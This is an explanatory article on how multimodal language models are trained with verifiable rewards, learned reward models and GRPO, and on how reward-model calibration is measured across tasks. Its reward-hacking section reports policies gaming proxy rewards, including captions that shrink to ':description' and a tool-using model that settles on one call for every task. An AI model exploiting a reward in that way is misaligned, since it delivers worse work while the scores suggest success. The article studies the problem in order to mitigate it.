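# Combining several reward signals to train multimodal language models, and the calibration of single reward models across tasks

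## How do rewards train a multimodal language model?

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually train one in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text and captioned pictures, and then to imitate good example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training an open model with ten billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens of prediction and about 226 billion of imitation, followed by 1,400 iterations of reinforcement learning.

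The possible sources of the reward depend on the task. Suppose the training set holds two prompts. One is a picture of a triangle with two angles given as 50 and 60 degrees, and the model has to find the third. The other is a photograph of a dog chasing a red frisbee across a park, and the model has to describe it. Finding the angle is a checkable task, since only 70 degrees is right. Describing the photograph is an open-ended task: many descriptions would do, and two good ones might share few words.

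### Policy, rollouts and update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses. Given the image, the prompt and the tokens written so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete response, produced by drawing tokens from those probabilities until the response ends. Because the draws involve chance, the same prompt can produce different rollouts. For each prompt, the STEP3-VL team drew 16 rollouts on checkable tasks and 8 on open-ended ones. In the triangle example, some rollouts might subtract correctly and reach 70, while others misread a label and reach 80.

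The update compares the rewards, then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse. The advantage is the number that sets the direction and size of this change. Most methods also limit the change. The widely used recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a text-only reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does this in two ways. It caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting a response's probability, and it adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither limit measures whether the answer is good, so answer quality affects the update only through the reward.

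### Marking the triangle

A short program is enough to score answers to the triangle problem. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the usual setup for multimodal models, in which the policy writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, and a verifier compares that answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

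Exact matching, though, can reject a correct answer, such as "70°" or an equivalent fraction when the verifier expects "70". The STEP3-VL team therefore used a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to compare answers with the reference, and reported steadier training than with string matching. For tasks such as pointing at an object, they needed no language model because they could compute a graded score from the overlap between the region the policy marks and the correct region, or from the distance between two points.

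Even a perfect verifier of final answers does not check how the model reached them, so a rollout that guesses the correct answer gets the same reward as one that derives it. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of whether multimodal models use all the images in a prompt, raises the same problem for questions that need several images, where the reward cannot distinguish an answer read off one image from an answer that combines them.

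### Learning a score for the photograph

No program can look up the correct description of the dog, but an annotator can say which of two descriptions is better, and a reward model learns from many such choices. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a seven-billion-parameter multimodal model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on about 190,000 comparisons, about 70% of which included images. Human annotators made some of the judgements, and other AI models made much of the rest.

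The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits the ranking of sports teams. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one description scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

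$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred response, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as above. If two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator preferred the higher-scoring one and 1.31 when they preferred the other, so disagreements change the scores much more than agreements do.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions. They are that every response has one fixed value for its prompt, that a personal bias affects how each annotator judges that value, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The data are also far sparser than in sport. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots this way had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A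 response in a reward model's training set is typically compared with only one other response, once, so the reward model has to generalise from what responses have in common.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both descriptions of the dog changes neither the probability nor the loss. Since the two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, the loss would not change even if every prompt had its own hidden offset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their loss trains the model to rank responses "without explicitly calibrating the absolute reward scores". So a score of 4 on the triangle and a score of 4 on the photograph need not mean the same thing. The 73%, however, is a stated confidence, and calibration is the question of whether annotators agree with the ranking that often.

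### Judges, references and behaviour

Developers can prompt an existing model to act as a judge instead of training a scorer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multimodal models from Alibaba, describes judges that grade each response against a reference answer on several criteria. The STEP3-VL team trained its own judge, which reasons in writing before it scores a rollout against a response from a stronger model. The reference helps the judge but also narrows what it checks. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge lists the differences between two captions and checks each one against the image. The paper acknowledges that the judge may well miss an aspect of the picture if the reference caption omits it.

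Similarity to a reference can also be used directly as the reward. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, which works poorly for long captions. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) uses a more flexible measure. A tiny model with 22 million parameters turns the response and the reference into lists of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. This takes little compute, but it measures similarity in topic and wording more than truth, so a caption that gets the colour of the frisbee wrong could still score well.

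*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives photo captions a checkable reward. A language model that cannot see the photograph reads the policy's caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, such as what colour the frisbee is. The reward is the share of questions it answers correctly. This measures a caption's usefulness instead of relying on taste, but it ignores anything the questions don't cover.

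Behavioural rewards score how a response is given, not whether it is correct. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags carries the same weight as the reward for a right answer, and a later stage adds a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because it made the output more readable. Length rewards can discourage responses that are too long or too short. Yang and colleagues give full marks up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072, to stop the policy from padding its captions until they cover every possible question. Gulhane and Indurthi found that answers kept getting shorter, so they penalise a wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest right one. The STEP3-VL team also addresses content, cancelling the reward when a response cites an invented source and penalising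 unjustified certainty.

Teams disagree on how much of this is necessary. For its reasoning stage, the Qwen3-VL team specifies the format in prompts and gives no separate reward for it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of mostly text-only work, reports evidence that accuracy rewards and a good prompt can be enough, and warns that policies can exploit format rewards too.

### Turning rewards into advantages

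A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other rollouts did. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a text-only paper, replaced that network with a simple comparison and named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The procedure draws a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each

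$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy attempts the triangle four times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, and it applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, 0.58, which gives ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

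If all four rollouts are wrong, the mean reward is 0, every difference from the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Four correct rollouts also give advantages of 0, because each reward of 1 equals the mean. In both cases the reward contributes nothing to the policy update, and the computing time spent on those rollouts is wasted.

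Developers therefore choose prompts of moderate difficulty. The STEP3-VL team made 24 attempts at each checkable prompt and kept only those with some successes and some failures. The Qwen3-VL team removed multimodal prompts on which all 16 attempts failed, and later those with a pass rate above 90%. Neither team used plain GRPO, but both wanted prompts the model could still learn from. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which works only with text, filters later in the process, collecting rollouts with nonzero advantage and updating the policy only when they fill a batch.

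The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. If one rollout in 16 solves the triangle, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them do. This may be desirable for a rare correct answer, but it is less so for a learned score. If a reward model gives four descriptions of the dog 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise, then changes the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong angle.

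Subtracting the group mean removes any constant that a reward model adds to the score of every answer to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and GRPO uses only these comparisons.

### Reward hacking

Every signal described so far is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. The policy produces varied rollouts, some of which happen to score well for bad reasons. The update makes those rollouts more common, so reward hacking requires no intention to cheat.

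Yang and colleagues trained a small multimodal model to write captions, using a learned reward model called UnifiedReward. The captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". They attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. With a different judge, the captions became long passages only loosely tied to the picture. On tests where a text-only model answers questions from the caption, the average score fell from 39.9 to 38.4 with UnifiedReward and rose to 42.5 with the other judge, compared with 48.3 for their own question-based reward. The comparison with their own reward favors their method because the test closely resembles that reward, but this does not affect the finding that captions collapsed under UnifiedReward.

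This can still happen with several rewards. The Qwen3-VL team trained a model that can call image tools, rewarding it for correct answers and coherent reasoning. The model drifted towards making a single tool call whatever the task required, so the team added a third reward for making a suitable number of calls.

### One score or several

There is a practical case for scoring both the triangle and the photograph with a single learned reward model. *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu's (2025) survey of reward methods, observes that developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks but have to write rules for each one, although rules are simpler and usually more stable. Wang and colleagues built Skywork-VL Reward as a general-purpose reward model, with training data ranging from image descriptions to physics problems.

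Gulhane and Indurthi argue against relying on a single reward model. They write that such rewards "often lack confidence calibration across domain-specific tasks", and give the example of a fluent but false account of a mathematical diagram that earns a high score because it reads well. They propose a hybrid reward that uses rules for checkable prompts and a learned score for the others. However, they offer poor calibration as an explanation and measured only how well the trained policies did on benchmarks. A policy can do badly under a reward model for reasons unrelated to confidence.

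Developers often use different rewards for different kinds of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and adds preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. STEP3-VL separates checkable prompts from open-ended ones altogether, and *ASTERISM* describes pairing verifiable rewards with preference models as common among recent multimodal models. But a team with a reliable verifier for geometry problems would probably use it however good its reward model was, so this practice is weak evidence that a single score fails. Better evidence would show how often a reward model ranks answers correctly on each kind of task, and whether its confidence changes with its accuracy.

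## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated?

Researchers who train models with rewards use "calibration" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others. First, a reward model is calibrated on pairs if annotators agree with its ranking about 73% of the time when the score gap implies 73% confidence. Second, its scores are calibrated across prompts if a 4 indicates the same quality on every prompt. Third, the policy (the model being trained) is calibrated if the answers it says it is 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time.

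*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy's confidence from the reward model's. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a text-only reward model for calibration on pairs and, separately, for comparability across prompts. Gulhane and Indurthi write that single rewards lack calibration across tasks, but do not say which property they mean. They also call their rule-based reward "well-calibrated", probably meaning something closer to "trustworthy", since a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 expresses no degrees of confidence.

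The policy's stated confidence reveals little about the reward model. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has multimodal models state their confidence in each answer and compares it with their accuracy. In *SAVOR* (2026), also on multimodal models, ordinary GRPO training raised accuracy but made the stated confidence less reliable. Even a perfect verifier would not prevent this, because its reward does not depend on the confidence the policy states.

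### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The standard definition comes from work on classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

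A reward model that picks the better of two responses is a classifier. Its prediction is the higher-scoring response, and its confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the gap between the two scores. The true label is the annotator's choice or, on a checkable task, the verifier's result. If annotators split 60 to 40 over two captions, the calibrated gap is about 0.41. A gap of 2 would still rank the captions correctly, but it would imply 88% confidence instead of 60%.

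Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, for instance from 70% to 80% and from 80% to 90%. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, but the expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account:

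$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs fall in a bin with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 40 fall in a bin with 60% average confidence and 65% accuracy. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

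A low ECE does not make a reward model useful. A model that gives every response the same score is 50% confident on every pair, and if it breaks ties at random it is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports a milder case with text-only reward models. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs from one dataset lowered the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, because the bad labels pulled the models' confidence towards 50%. Accuracy fell only slightly, staying above 93% of its peak on that dataset.

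### When every label is 1

The ECE is meaningless if we take the model's probability for the preferred response as its confidence and give every pair the label 1. This mistake is easy to make because preference datasets usually list the preferred response first.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs and ranks 80 of them correctly. It gives the preferred response a probability of 0.8 on those 80 pairs and 0.2 on the other 20, where it ranks the rejected response higher. Because every label is 1, the preferred response wins 100% of the time in both bins. The gaps between predicted probability and win rate are therefore 20 and 80 points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points instead of zero.

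Shen and colleagues solve the problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the label 1 when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The 0.8 bin then holds the 80 correctly ranked pairs, labeled 1, and the 20 wrongly ranked pairs, now reversed and labeled 0. The share of 1s is 80% in the 0.8 bin and 20% in the 0.2 bin. Both match the predicted probabilities, so the ECE is zero. The result is the same if we compare the model's confidence in the response it scores higher, which is always between 0.5 and 1, with how often annotators preferred that response.

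The same issue arises outside language models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which includes control tasks learned from images, puts the preferred item second in every pair, so its reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

A developer can correct a reward model's confidence without retraining it. Let $z$ be the score gap between two responses and $\sigma$ the Bradley-Terry function, which converts that gap into the probability that the first response is better. Platt scaling replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(az+b)$, and temperature scaling replaces it with $\sigma(z/T)$. The developer chooses the parameters that maximize the likelihood of held-out comparisons. With $T = 2$, a gap of 2 implies 73% confidence instead of 88%. Because $T$ is positive, the same response still has the higher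 probability. If the held-out set contains each pair in both orders, equal scores have to give 50%, so the best value of $b$ is zero. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on a standard set of images in 100 classes. They trace the overconfidence to the training loss. Even after a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss by becoming more confident. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property, because widening the gap between the two scores in a correctly ranked pair always lowers it.

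Scaling can also provide confidences for reward models that were not trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Peng and colleagues trained theirs to predict user satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, so the gap between two scores did not directly correspond to a probability. They fitted Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and measured an ECE of under 3% on the other half. Both halves came from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues assume this for all such corrections, so a temperature that works for chat may be wrong for geometry.

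### A pooled error of zero

Suppose a reward model is 80% confident on each of 200 pairs. It correctly ranks 95 of the 100 pairs from photograph questions and 65 of the 100 from mathematics questions. Overall, it is right on 160 pairs, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. Yet its confidence is 15 points too low on photographs and 15 points too high on mathematics.

A single temperature cannot correct this, because the best value for the pooled pairs is $T = 1$, which changes nothing. A separate temperature for each task would work, but it requires knowing which task each prompt belongs to. The model's score gap is 1.39 on every pair. For photographs, 95% confidence requires a gap of 2.94, so the temperature should be about 0.47. For mathematics, 65% confidence requires a gap of 0.62, so the temperature should be about 2.24.

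Thies and colleagues describe the same kind of averaging in weather forecasts. A forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. Grouping the days by the chance of rain alone hides the error. Their stricter kind of calibration groups days by the whole forecast for sun, rain and snow, which can separate the two kinds. This does not help with pairs of responses, because the probability of one response winning fixes the probability of the other, leaving nothing else to group by. Finding the error there requires splitting the pairs by task.

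Splitting the pairs into small groups makes the estimates noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs, its measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average, just by chance. With ten pairs, the average difference is about 10 points. An error of 15 points on 100 pairs is too large to be noise, but the same error on a handful of pairs from one bin of one task could easily be chance.

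### Scores for different prompts

Even if a reward model is perfectly calibrated on pairs in every task, its scores may not be comparable between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score gaps, so a constant $c(x)$ added to every score for prompt $x$ cancels: $[r(x,y^{+}) + c(x)] - [r(x,y^{-}) + c(x)] = r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})$. The constant therefore changes neither the confidence nor the accuracy on pairs. But if $c$ is 5 for the triangle and 0 for the photograph, a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 4" might accept wrong angles and reject good descriptions. Conversely, multiplying all of a calibrated model's scores by 10 keeps the order of all responses to all prompts but makes the confidence on pairs far too high.

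*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well thresholds transfer, using six text-only reward models. For each model, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset kept between 26% and 35% of the other half. On a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, since the responses in the two datasets come from different sources, but either way a developer who expected to keep 30% would keep far more.

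Differences in score level between prompts can contain useful information, even in reward models trained only on pairs, whose loss permits an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it made the kept responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The levels are probably informative because one network scores the responses to every prompt, so features that distinguish good responses from bad ones for one prompt also affect its scores for others.

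Developers can also train a reward model to give scores that are comparable across prompts. If the model is trained to predict ratings directly, the loss penalises a wrong constant, because it compares each score with a number on a fixed scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the part of the loss that matches each prompt's average rating. With that part, the larger model ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly (75.3% against 76.1%), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points higher. Accuracy within prompts therefore doesn't reliably show how well a model selects across them. Sun and colleagues suggest having annotators compare responses to different prompts. The two prompts' constants then no longer cancel, so the loss depends on their difference.

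Peng and colleagues measure comparability as the probability that a response users liked scores higher than one they disliked, even if the two responses answer different prompts. On 948 responses, their model did much better on this measure than several models trained on pairs. However, they labelled the test responses with the same procedure as their training data, which favours their model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Peng and colleagues' model to select HelpSteer responses, the average rating was 3.24, no better than the 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main models.

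### What survives in the policy update

Differences between prompts matter less in GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. How much less depends on how the method computes the advantage. Suppose the scores for each prompt are stretched and shifted by amounts that depend on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = a(x)\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a(x) > 0$$

The mean of the group becomes $a(x)\,\mathrm{mean}(r) + b(x)$, and the standard deviation becomes $a(x)\,\mathrm{std}(r)$. The full GRPO advantage is then

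$$\frac{r'_i - \mathrm{mean}(r')}{\mathrm{std}(r')} = \frac{a(x)\,[r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)]}{a(x)\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ disappear. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives essentially this proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) checks the result numerically on fixed groups of responses. (The small constant that implementations add to the denominator makes it slightly inexact when scores are nearly equal.)

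Some methods subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage is then $a(x)\,[r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)]$, so the shift disappears but the stretch remains. Here are four rollouts for each of two prompts, with the second set of scores equal to the first multiplied by 10 and raised by 5:

| Scores | Mean subtracted | Full GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
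| 15, 25, 25, 35 | −10, 0, 0, 10 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

If only the mean is subtracted, the second prompt's advantages are ten times larger. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling all of a prompt's advantages by some factor scales that prompt's contribution to the gradient by the same factor. Tasks on which the reward model's scores span a wider range therefore get larger updates, whether or not these are warranted.

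Two common variants have the same weakness. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on multimodal models that inspect very large images, uses the average of the other rollouts in the group as the baseline for each rollout. This gives the same advantages as subtracting the group mean, apart from a constant factor. It then divides all advantages in a batch by one number, which changes the size of the whole step but not the balance between prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also notes that only a standard deviation computed for each prompt adapts to that prompt. If a method instead subtracted one mean for the whole batch, the shifts would remain too, and even bad answers to a high-scoring prompt could receive positive advantages.

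Gulhane and Indurthi subtract only the group mean, because dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts extra weight based on their difficulty. Skipping the division removes one source of uneven weighting, but in a hybrid reward the balance between prompts then depends on the reward model's scale. If the learned scores for one photograph run from −5 to 5, that prompt will influence the policy far more than the triangle prompt, where the verifier returns only 0 or 1.

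Full normalisation also discards the information in a well-calibrated gap. If two descriptions score 2.01 and 2.00, the gap implies only 50.25% confidence that the first is better, which is almost no preference, but normalisation enlarges it anyway. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose rewards vary little. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a text-only study, removing the division raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6% when the reward was a learned score. The change made little difference on mathematics problems, where the rewards of 0 and 1 contain no such noise.

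Correcting a reward model's confidence task by task may therefore have no effect on training. In the example with 200 pairs, the two temperatures multiply the score gaps by about 2.1 on photographs and 0.45 on mathematics. Full GRPO normalisation cancels both factors. If GRPO subtracts only the mean, photographs get almost five times as much weight relative to mathematics as before. That may be sensible, since the reward model is more accurate on photographs, but correcting confidence this way also means deciding how much to train on each task.

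### Wrong rankings

None of these adjustments changes which response scores higher. After temperature scaling, the example model's confidence on mathematics is right, but it still ranks 35 of the 100 pairs incorrectly. If it scores a wrong solution 3 and a correct one 1, multiplying both scores by a positive number or adding a constant to both leaves the wrong solution ahead, and training makes that solution more likely. A smaller positive multiplier can weaken this effect when the training method subtracts only the mean, but it can't reverse it. A negative multiplier would reverse it, but would also reverse the 65 correct rankings.

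Gulhane and Indurthi's example of a fluent but false account of a diagram is a wrong ranking of this kind. A perfectly calibrated reward model would also misrank 35 of every 100 pairs where its confidence was 65%. Showing poor calibration therefore requires many pairs from the same task, with the model's confidence recorded for each, rather than one high score for a bad answer.

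## How reliable are multimodal reward models from task to task?

Researchers have measured the calibration of a few text-only reward models, but they pooled all tasks into one figure. For multimodal reward models, the evidence is mostly about accuracy, which differs widely between tasks. Several experiments help explain why.

### Calibration of text-only reward models

Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts come with four responses, one of them correct. To turn scores into confidence, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_4$ on the Bradley-Terry scale, the probability that response $i$ is the best is

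$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

They sorted the probabilities of all four responses to every prompt into ten bins and computed one expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for each reward model. Then they checked whether the models with the lowest ECE were also the most accurate.

The two rankings mostly agreed, but not exactly, so a developer could find a model that does well on one measure and less well on the other. The link was strongest for safety prompts and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, which set a constraint that a program can check. Thies and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that safety and relevance come in degrees, which confidence can reflect, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

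Each model's ECE covers all the categories together, so the weak link for mathematics means that a model's overall calibration is a poor guide to its accuracy on mathematics. It doesn't show whether the model's confidence on mathematics is wrong, because that would require an ECE computed from the mathematics prompts alone.

Pooling the four responses also makes errors look smaller. Suppose a reward model gives its top response a 97% probability of being correct and the other three 1% each. If the top response is correct 70% of the time, its gap is 27 points. The others are each correct 10% of the time on average, a gap of 9 points. The ECE is (27 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 13.5 points, half the gap for the top response, which is the one that matters.

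*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much wider range of ECEs. Its text-only reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. To measure calibration, the paper groups the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares the model's probabilities with labels verified by GPT-4o and human annotators. The ECE was 26.72% for a baseline identified only as "Qwen-2.5-32B", 10.62% for the new model, and 5.18% for a version also trained on bad, normal and good labels.

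The paper concludes that the extra training prevents overconfidence, but accuracy also rose, from 69.56% for the baseline to 90.90% for the best version. This 21.3-point gain nearly equals the 21.5-point fall in ECE. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was about 96%. The training would then have raised accuracy without lowering average confidence.

The ECE of under 3% that Peng and colleagues obtained after Platt scaling comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety. The exact figure was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. However, they fitted one correction to all four domains and reported one ECE. The smaller of their two models ranked 65.8% of the code pairs correctly, 75.6% of the mathematics pairs, and 90.4% of the pairs where the right response was a refusal. Unless its confidence varied with its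 accuracy, overconfidence in some domains could have cancelled underconfidence in others, as in the example with 200 pairs.

Confidence was still useful for filtering. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps, accuracy rose from about 78% to 87%. The model's score gaps may be smaller for the harder pairs within a task, or they may only be smaller on harder tasks. Because the result is pooled across tasks, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

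### Confidence of multimodal judges

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the expected calibration error (ECE) or a reliability diagram, split by task, for a trained multimodal reward model. Gulhane and Indurthi's claim that single rewards lack calibration across tasks therefore still lacks direct evidence.

The closest study, *ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025), tested prompted judges. It gave 14 multimodal models worked solutions to 1,200 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and asked how likely each step was to be correct. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave correct steps a probability 48 points higher than steps with errors. The difference was 31 points for GPT-4o and 3 points for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Harmless changes, such as a synonym in the text or a rotated picture, altered InternVL3-38B's stated confidence on 62% of steps.

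Their calibration score is harder to interpret. It combines the ECE with the difference between the ECE on correct steps and the ECE on wrong ones, and a perfectly calibrated judge can score badly on that difference. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that each of 100 steps is correct, and 80 of them are. Its ECE is 20 points on the correct steps, where its accuracy is 100%, and 80 points on the wrong ones, where its accuracy is 0%. The difference is 60 points, even though the judge is perfectly calibrated. The problems also all have known answers, so the benchmark can't be used to compare the triangle with the photograph.

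Work on related kinds of judge suggests that overconfidence is common. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) calls it a known problem in text-only judges, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured the ECE of 14 models on a text benchmark. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) improves the confidence of multimodal judges by combining several prompts, chosen according to the kind of image. However, those judges grade generated images, not written answers.

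### Accuracy by task

Accuracy is a different property from calibration, but it matters more in training, because rescaling the scores cannot correct a wrong ranking.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 comparisons, each between a better and a worse response to a prompt with an image. The comparisons cover six domains: correctness of long answers such as captions, preference between long answers, knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about pictures. For knowledge and mathematics, both responses came from the same model, so a judge could not pick the better one by recognising a stronger model's style. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, and the team discarded about 40% of these samples for flawed reasoning that a verifier checking only the final answer would have missed.

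The best judges in early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better response 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yasunaga and colleagues identify reasoning and safety as weak areas. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 87.2% of short visual questions but only 68.9% of mathematics pairs and 55.5% of coding pairs. Safety covers two very different tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.2% on recognising hateful memes but 94.5% on avoiding bias, where the right reply to "Is this person rich or poor?" is that the picture doesn't show it.

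All three leading judges were less accurate on the correctness of long general answers (about 63%) than on mathematics (68% to 69%), so learned judges do not always do better on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones. The gap may be partly due to the labels, since annotators were unanimous on about three quarters of their correctness judgements and some of the pairs are therefore debatable. Differences between domains reflect the choice of pairs as well as the skill of the judge.

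That first test covered only prompted judges, because few trained multimodal reward models were public. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared prompted judges with trained reward models on the 4,711 pairs that Yasunaga and colleagues had released, which leave out the memes. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two models of each kind ranked correctly. DT2IT-MRM is the paper's own reward model, with eight billion parameters.

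| Domain | Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | GPT-5.2 (judge) | Skywork-VL Reward (trained) | DT2IT-MRM (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 63.5 | 60.7 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| General preference | 67.7 | 57.5 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Knowledge | 66.3 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 55.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 52.6 |
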